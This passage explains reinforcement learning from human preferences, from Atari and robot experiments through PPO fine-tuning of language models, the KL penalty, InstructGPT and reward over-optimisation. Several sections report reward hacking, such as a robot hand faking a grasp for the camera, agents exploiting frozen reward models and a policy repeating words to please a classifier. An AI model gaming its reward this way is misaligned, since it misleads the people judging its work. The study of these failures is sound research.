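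Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. Scores of 10 and 4 predict that people will prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time, not 65%, so the comparisons contain some information about scale. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons would reveal the scale if people's errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order of the clips.

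The order of preference alone is sometimes not enough to choose an action. Suppose one action leads to outcome A or outcome C with equal probability, another always leads to B, and people always prefer A to B and B to C. If A, B and C are worth 1, 0.4 and 0, the first action is better because its average value is 0.5. If B is worth 0.6 instead, the second action is better, even though people's comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases.

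In practice, the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary. Many experiments use a simulated annotator that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so pushing the scores further apart almost always lowers the loss. The final scale then depends on regularisation and on when training stops. With real people, the scale reflects how consistent their choices are, which is unrelated to the reward size that suits the reinforcement learning algorithm.

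Multiplying all rewards by 10 would make the policy gradient ten times larger and the entropy bonus ten times weaker by comparison, even though the same policy would still earn the most reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari, which let them keep the algorithms' usual settings.

People normally compare a language model's replies to the same prompt, so their comparisons do not determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several conventions that resolve this, such as subtracting the average reward for each prompt.

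### Results with policy gradients

Christiano and colleagues used A2C on Atari and TRPO on simulated robots because they expected policy gradient methods to work better with a reward that changes during training. Both algorithms train on fresh experience scored by the latest reward model, whereas an ordinary replay memory would be full of rewards from outdated models. The changing reward required one adjustment to TRPO, a larger entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring in case the reward model's ranking of actions changes.

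On eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to TRPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives earlier guidance, because it also rewards behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved a useful hint.

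The Atari experiments covered the seven games from the first DQN paper, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. Results were more mixed:

- On Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or nearly matched training on the score.
- On Seaquest and Q*bert, agents with simulated labels eventually came close but learned more slowly. With human labels, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.
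- On Breakout and Space Invaders, agents improved a lot but never caught up.
- On Enduro, human labels beat training on the score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The labels took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing, so further savings on labels would not have made training much cheaper.

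The method also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the agent practised for about 70 simulated hours meanwhile, and that researchers who spent two hours writing a reward function by hand got a less elegant backflip. It also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

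### A DQN agent with a changing reward

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) showed that a value-based agent could learn from comparisons too. The agent used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an extension of DQN. Before playing, a DQfD agent trains on a few recorded games by an expert, with an extra loss that pushes the value of the expert's action above those of the other actions. The recordings stay in the replay memory permanently.

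The obstacle is the one that led Christiano and colleagues to prefer policy gradients: a replay memory keeps rewards from outdated models. Ibarz and colleagues solved this by leaving the reward out of the memory. Each entry holds the state, the action and the next state, and whenever the program draws a minibatch, the current reward model computes the rewards:

$$y = \hat{r}_{\text{current}}(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

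(Their reward model looks only at the screen, because adding the action did not help. The formula leaves out DQfD's refinements to the target.)

Suppose an early reward model gives "Sure thing" 0.3 and a later one gives it 1.0. If the memory had stored the 0.3, every replay of that transition would pull the estimate for "thing" back towards 0.3. Recomputing the reward with the later model gives the old transition the correct target of 1.0. The Q-network's estimates are still based on the old reward and need time to adjust. Ibarz and colleagues held the reward model fixed for 100,000 agent steps at a time, long enough for the Q-network to be copied to the target network about 12 times.

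"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested an agent on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them simulated. Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation of the expert alone on seven games, even with only about 1,000 comparisons. The agent was superhuman on two, Pong and Enduro, where it scored 19 and 1,200 against the expert's averages of −8 and 641. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They were essential on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained with comparisons alone made no progress, because an annotator can't prefer a clip of the agent finding a key, for example, if the agent never finds one.

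Agents trained on real annotators' comparisons did worse than those trained on simulated ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The real annotators mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs and also taught a different goal. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.

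### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then tested whether a finished reward model could replace the game score. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier by being accurate from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. During training, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score fell, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

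The same loopholes can appear while annotators are still comparing clips, but they don't last. Once the agent starts to exploit one, the annotator sees clips of that behaviour and ranks them lower, and retraining the reward model on those comparisons corrects the error. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the true score during normal training, but exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward model.

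Christiano and colleagues had found a related problem when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips showed only a beginner's play, so the reward model captured only part of the goal.

Too much data from skilled play can also make a reward model worse at training new agents. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-reward test on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. When they gave the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new agents trained on its frozen reward model performed worse. Almost all the comparisons in those runs came from good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that this made the reward model a poor guide for beginners.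 In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, because their mistaken high scores rarely coincided. Both environments are simple, so the cause and the remedy may not carry over to larger problems.

A good score by the original agent is weak evidence that its reward model is right, because the reward model only had to be accurate for the behaviour that agent produced while learning. Language models trained for too long on a fixed reward model can similarly start producing text that it scores inaccurately.

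### Preference learning with different algorithms

Ibarz and colleagues compared their DQN agent, without demonstrations, with the policy gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues on six games:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | A2C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
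| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

DQN scores far higher than A2C on Breakout and Enduro, and A2C scores far higher on Beam Rider. Pong and Seaquest are close, and on Q*bert the order depends on the number of labels. A2C's zeros on Enduro probably reflect its difficulty with exploring that game more than a problem with learning from comparisons. The label counts differ, and Ibarz and colleagues also changed how they chose clips and used one reward model instead of three, so the table is not a controlled test. On two games DQN scored higher with half the labels, which suggests that the scores are quite noisy. Still, the table shows that learning from comparisons works with both action values and policy gradients, and that neither is better on every game.

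Later work in robotics favoured off-policy learning. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy and a Q-network together from a replay memory, and recalculated every reward in the memory each time the reward model changed. On three walking and running tasks, its agent learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons and matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. With the same number of comparisons, a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match PPO trained on the true reward.

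Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from letting its agent first explore without any reward, so that the first clips would show more varied behaviour. This exploration also improved the PPO version on two of the three tasks. Recalculating the rewards made a large difference by itself on a four-legged walking task. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this recalculation as a core feature of PEBBLE and three later methods, and reports that performance suffered when some of the stored transitions kept their old rewards.

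## Fine-tuning a language model with PPO

PPO trains an Atari agent from scratch, but a pretrained language model can already write fluently, so PPO has to make replies with high reward-model scores more probable without damaging what the model learned before. OpenAI researchers developed the usual procedure in three papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue passages from books in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, focused on summaries, with larger models and more careful labelling. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT.

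### The four networks

A PPO run uses four networks, all of them language models or modified copies of one:

| Network | Output | Starting point | During PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next token | The supervised model | Changes |
| Reference model | The same, for comparison | The supervised model | Frozen |
| Reward model | One score for a finished reply | The supervised model with a new output layer, after training on comparisons | Frozen |
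| Critic | The expected return at each token | The reward model | Changes |

The supervised model is trained to imitate human demonstrations. The policy and the reference model are identical at first and diverge as the policy changes. Starting the critic from the reward model helps because the critic can then already score finished replies and only has to learn to score unfinished ones.

The networks can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic with all of them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them a worse starting point for the critic, and they would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. Even so, the largest run needed about 362 billion parameters across the four networks during training, although using the finished model requires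 only the policy.

### The training loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes a reply to each. The program records the log-probability of every token.
2. The reward model gives each finished reply a score.
3. The reference model computes its own log-probability for every token of the same replies. It does not write anything, so it can process all the tokens of a reply at once.
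4. The program combines the scores and the two sets of log-probabilities into a reward for each token.
5. The critic estimates a value at each token, and GAE turns the rewards and values into advantages.
6. The program divides the batch into minibatches and takes clipped PPO steps on the policy, along with steps that reduce the critic's squared error.
7. It discards the batch and returns to the first step with the updated policy.

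PPO training for InstructGPT split each batch of 512 replies into eight minibatches and used each reply once. The run covered 256,000 replies, or 500 batches and 4,000 gradient steps. Each prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new reply each time.

Long replies need a special rule because generation stops at a fixed maximum length. Lambert warns that if replies are often cut off, the reward model has to score a kind of text it wasn't trained on, and its scores become unpredictable. The usual solution is to score only replies that end with the end-of-sequence token and give the others a fixed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar rule for summaries, giving a reward of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens.

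### The reward for each token

The reward at step $t$ is a deduction for moving away from the reference model, plus the reward model's score $R(x, y)$ if the token is the last one:

$$r_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{at every other token} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that in the two-token example $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.65 and that of "thing" after "Sure" from 0.6 to 0.75. If the policy now writes "Sure thing", the deductions are

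$$0.1 \times \ln \frac{0.65}{0.5} = 0.026, \qquad 0.1 \times \ln \frac{0.75}{0.6} = 0.022$$

The reward for "Sure" is −0.026, the reward for "thing" is $1 - 0.022 = 0.978$, and the return is 0.951. The same calculation for all four replies gives:

| Reply | New probability | Score | First deduction | Second deduction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 0.4875 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.951 |
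| Sure way | 0.1625 | 0 | 0.026 | −0.047 | 0.021 |
| No way | 0.3150 | 0.4 | −0.036 | 0 | 0.436 |
| No thing | 0.0350 | 0 | −0.036 | 0 | 0.036 |

A token that has become less likely receives a small bonus because its log-ratio is negative. On average, though, the total deduction is $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which cannot be negative. Here the divergence is 0.078, so the average penalty is 0.008. The average score has risen from 0.48 to 0.614, which far outweighs the penalty.

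The critic learns to predict the return after these deductions. If it has learned perfectly, it predicts 0.606 at the start and 0.745 after "Sure". The advantage of "thing" is then $0.978 - 0.745 = 0.233$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the estimated advantage of "Sure" is $-0.026 + 0.745 - 0.606 + 0.95 \times 0.233 = 0.334$. Both advantages are positive, so the next PPO steps on this reply make both tokens more likely.

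Subtracting the whole penalty at the end of the reply instead would give the same total return. Subtracting it token by token places each deduction at the token that caused it, so the critic doesn't have to learn which of 500 tokens caused the divergence from the reference model.

### What the penalty does to the best policy

Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

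$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, one can substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

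The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. The best policy is therefore $\pi_{\text{opt}}$, which reweights the reference model's replies and gives zero probability to any reply that has zero probability under the reference model.

In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ is a weak penalty, and the optimal policy writes "Sure thing" 99.6% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, it writes "Sure thing" 47% of the time and "No way" 39%, compared with 30% and 45% for the reference model. Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by 10, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

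PPO may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model, using a sentiment classifier as the reward so they could estimate the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, a significant gap remained, and longer training closed most of it. The length of a run therefore also limits how far the policy moves.

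Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. It also acts as an entropy bonus, because the negative KL divergence equals the policy's entropy plus the average log-probability of its replies under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues add that the penalty was part of the task in their style experiments, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty in the sentiment experiment, the policy wrote strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated as very positive.

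The entropy bonus does not fully preserve variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) partly explains why language models usually give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. The model's internal representations of different texts are often similar, so an update that makes a token more likely in one context also tends to make it more likely in others. Rewarded tokens come from the policy's own samples, so many are tokens it already favoured.

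### The penalty and the clip

The clip compares the policy with the one that wrote the last batch, while the penalty compares it with the fixed reference model.

In the example, the probability of "Sure" is now 0.65. This is 1.3 times the reference model's probability, but the ratio $\rho$ in PPO's objective is 1 because the current policy has just generated the batch. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a positive advantage can raise the probability until it reaches 0.78. If it does, the next batch starts with a ratio of 1 again and a new limit of 0.936.

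The clip alone therefore allows a large total change. Even if no ratio exceeded 1.2, a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to nearly 1 in fewer than 40 batches, and InstructGPT's training used 500. The penalty grows with the total change, so it can stop this drift.

The penalty is a poor substitute for the clip. The program computes the rewards, penalty included, once per batch, using the log-probabilities it recorded when the policy generated the replies. If the policy changes too much while PPO reuses the batch, the rewards do not reflect this until the next batch, when the policy may already be generating nonsense.

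Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work that had combined it with Q-learning. PPO does not require it, and Lambert notes that it has become less common as training has shifted towards reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Fixed or adaptive β

The three projects used different settings, although all of them set the discount to 1:

| | Styles and summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
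|---|---|---|---|
| Policy parameters | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Replies generated by PPO | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Replies per batch | 1,024 or 512 | 512 or 256 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| β | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adaptive for styles | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Critic | Shares the policy's network | Separate, same size as the policy | Separate, 6 billion parameters |

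A fixed $\beta$ keeps the objective the same throughout training. The policy moves away from the reference model as long as the gain in score exceeds the penalty. However, the final KL divergence is hard to predict. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare.

Their adaptive method sets a target for the divergence and adjusts $\beta$ during training:

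$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 11, $\beta$ rises by 1%. Each adjustment changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments. The target was 10 for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. An adaptive $\beta$ is useful for comparing runs at the same distance from the reference model, but someone still has to choose the target, and the controller pushes the policy towards it whether or not the extra distance improves the replies.

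Small changes in a fixed $\beta$ can greatly change the final divergence. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies from the same starting point with the same reward model. The final divergence was 3.8 at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05, so halving $\beta$ increased the divergence fivefold. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached a divergence of 14 at $\beta = 0.05$, so the penalty deducted an average of 0.7 from each summary's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two summaries' scores differ by 0.7, people prefer the higher-scoring one about two times in three.

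The reward model's score cannot show which $\beta$ is best, because weaker penalties generally produce higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues therefore asked people to compare summaries from policies trained with different values of $\beta$. Moderate optimisation improved the summaries, but as the penalty weakened further, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's choices.

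### The critic, the discount and the number of passes

Sharing one network between the policy and the critic saves memory, which matters when each network has billions of parameters. But the critic's early errors are large, and correcting them changes the weights that the policy uses to generate text. Stiennon and colleagues tested a separate critic to prevent these updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training, and it led to clearly higher rewards than a shared network. They could also initialise the separate critic from the reward model, so the higher rewards may come from both the separation and the initialisation.

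Ziegler and colleagues had already tried to share a network between the policy and the reward model, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and be harder to exploit. They could not make it work because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had 2 million episodes. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks required so many passes over the labels that it overfitted.

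The penalty is another reason not to discount. With discounting, the return for the first token of a long reply would include that token's full penalty but only a small fraction of the final score. Training would then tend to keep the opening of each reply close to the reference model, even where a different opening led to a better answer.

For GAE, Stiennon and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which suits short texts. In a 48-token summary, the prediction error at the last token still has a weight of 9% in the first token's advantage. In a much longer reply, this weight would be practically zero, which is a reason to move $\lambda$ closer to 1.

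Making more passes over each batch gets more training from replies that take a lot of compute to generate and score, but it also makes the data more off-policy. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common. Ziegler and colleagues took four steps, each on the whole batch, while InstructGPT made a single pass of eight steps, each on part of the batch. PPO's original robot experiments took 320 steps per batch. A bad update can undo more learning in a pretrained model than in a robot controller that starts from random weights, which is one argument for taking fewer steps.

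### Mixing in pretraining gradients

InstructGPT's first PPO runs made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an *alignment tax*, a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people want. To reduce it, they added a second term to the objective:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

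The new term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text $z$ from GPT-3's training data. The coefficient $\kappa$ was 27.8, and training used eight pretraining examples for every reply the policy wrote. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and they usually mean this version when they refer to InstructGPT. They also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised training that produced the policy's starting point, because this helped PPO.

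PPO-ptx reduced the performance losses on all the tests and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings. It still trailed GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation. Labellers liked its replies about as much as those from plain PPO, although larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Increasing $\beta$ is simpler than adding the pretraining term, but it worked less well. It greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on the two reading-comprehension tests. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures change only on the policy's replies to the training prompts. The policy can stay close to the reference model on those replies and still get worse at other kinds of text. The pretraining term directly covers a much wider range of text.

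### 2019: styles and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers saw four continuations or summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices using an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of choosing option $b$ is $e^{R_b} / \sum_i e^{R_i}$.

The style tasks needed little data. After a model was trained on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. In 77% of comparisons, people also preferred the results of training on human labels to those of training on a sentiment classifier.

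For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets and kept retraining the reward model as the policy improved. The table gives the percentage of articles on which labellers preferred the PPO model's summary:

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | 96% | 91% |
| A supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
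| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows the problem, which is that the model had learned to copy. It copied 71% of its sentences whole from the source on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, although it did skip greetings and other irrelevant openings. Copying kept the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the PPO model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model.

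The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four options about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only about 40% of the time. PPO had produced what the labellers rewarded, and the researchers blamed the result on the quality of the labels. They also found continuous labelling hard to manage, because by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model had often learned from that person's answers.

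### 2020: better labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. On a sample of comparisons between pairs of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

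The policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model. Of the larger PPO model's summaries, 45% received the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the human-written ones.

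Part of the improvement came from the PPO models writing longer summaries within the limit. After a statistical correction for length, the larger model's 70% fell to about 65%. Without any training on news summaries, that model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for that purpose.

These results do not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the labellers' work. Labelling took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to pay people to spend the same time writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. PPO also required a lot of computation, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

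They also tried a method without reinforcement learning, which generates $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest score. At the same average reward, people judged its summaries to be about as good as PPO's, and it stayed closer to the supervised model, with a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or only 5.2 for $N = 512$. However, with this $N$ it must generate 512 summaries for each one it returns, while PPO does most of its computation once, during training.

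### 2022: InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and replaced summarisation with tasks that customers had given OpenAI's models, including writing stories, brainstorming and answering questions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairs, so this was much faster than collecting comparisons one at a time. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and shuffling the pairs from all prompts together made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

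In 85% of comparisons, labellers preferred replies from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to replies from GPT-3. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Labellers even preferred replies from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a fairer test of the later training stages, and InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of replies and GPT-3 in 41%.

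The labellers who judged these models had also supplied the training data, which could have inflated the results. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The prompts might also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written them for its earlier versions, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3.

Training the largest model with PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 12 times as much as its supervised training but less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. It sometimes accepted false premises, and it hedged on questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward caution about uncertain claims.

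### Why these projects used PPO

None of the three papers contains an argument for PPO over other reinforcement learning algorithms. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) just name PPO as their algorithm. Stiennon and colleagues adapted their method, and Ouyang and colleagues say that they follow Stiennon and colleagues.

Christiano and colleagues had preferred policy gradients because their reward model changed during training. That reason applied to the 2019 summarisation experiments, but the later projects froze the reward model during each PPO run. Convenience probably mattered more, since OpenAI had developed PPO, Ziegler and colleagues used the company's existing implementation, and John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The three projects showed that PPO could fine-tune language models with human feedback, but their main human evaluations did not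 compare it with another reinforcement learning algorithm.

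## Checking a PPO run and diagnosing failures

During PPO, the reward-model score can keep rising while the replies get worse. Engineers therefore track several quantities together and read samples of the text. No threshold holds for every run, but each quantity has a typical healthy course:

| Quantity | Healthy run | Warning sign | What to check or change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | Rises, then levels off | Rises while people like the replies less | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, collect new comparisons |
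| KL from the reference model | Starts at 0 and grows smoothly | Jumps, or grows with no gain in quality | Lower the learning rate or raise β |
| Clipped tokens | None at the first step on a batch, few later | Some at the first step, or a rising share | Log-probability code, then learning rate and number of passes |
| Entropy | Falls slowly | Drops close to 0 early | Lower the learning rate, raise β or add an entropy bonus |
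| Critic's explained variance | Positive | Below 0 | Train the critic before the policy |
| Reply length | Changes, then settles | Grows until replies hit the limit | End-of-sequence handling, then the reward model's taste for length |

### The reward-model score

A reward score that starts at an odd level or never rises often points to a mistake in the code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project with open models and documented more than 20 implementation details. One is that the program must read the score at the end-of-sequence token. Reward-model training uses only that output, so the outputs at other tokens are meaningless. In one example they went as low as −7.04, while the actual score was 0.65. Huang and colleagues also shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero,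 which makes the curve easier to interpret.

A sign error is harder to notice, because training can still run smoothly. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would probably have led to gibberish, but the bug also reversed the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy towards low scores while keeping it close to natural language. In the two-token example with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for such an objective writes "Sure way" 77% of the time, because that reply receives no reward and is quite probable under the reference model.

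The real run was training for positive sentiment, and labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run. An easier precaution is to pass one clearly good and one clearly bad reply through the complete reward code before training and check that the good one scores higher.

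### Over-optimisation: the score against the KL divergence

Even a correctly computed score can mislead because of *over-optimisation*, which means training against a reward model beyond the point where true quality stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting large numbers of human judgements. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, kept 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's score, without a KL penalty, and scored the policy's replies with the gold model as well.

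The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in gold score fitted

$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where best-of-$N$ means sampling $N$ replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. For PPO the peak comes at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ were 0.9 and $b$ 0.3, the gold score would peak at 2.2 when the divergence reached about 55, fall to 1.5 at 200 and return to its starting level at about 400.

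These formulas describe the data and don't follow from a theory. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it must fail near the start of training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it held when they checked it at up to 60,000.

Several of their findings matter for someone deciding what to change:

- Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For PPO, $a$ could stay the same for all sizes and only $b$ changed.
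- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't help, but four times as many comparisons did.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
- A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early.

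The last result suggests that raising $\beta$ limits the damage from a bad reward model without improving the reward model itself. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings.

A gap between proxy and gold scores can be harmless. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for higher proxy scores then raises true quality by half a point, on average, for each point of proxy gain. True quality still rises in this case, so the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation, such as reward model errors that grow as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on.

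Later work has qualified the rise-and-fall pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every reply correctly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. Depending on the errors, true quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or fall and then recover.

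Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. Their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

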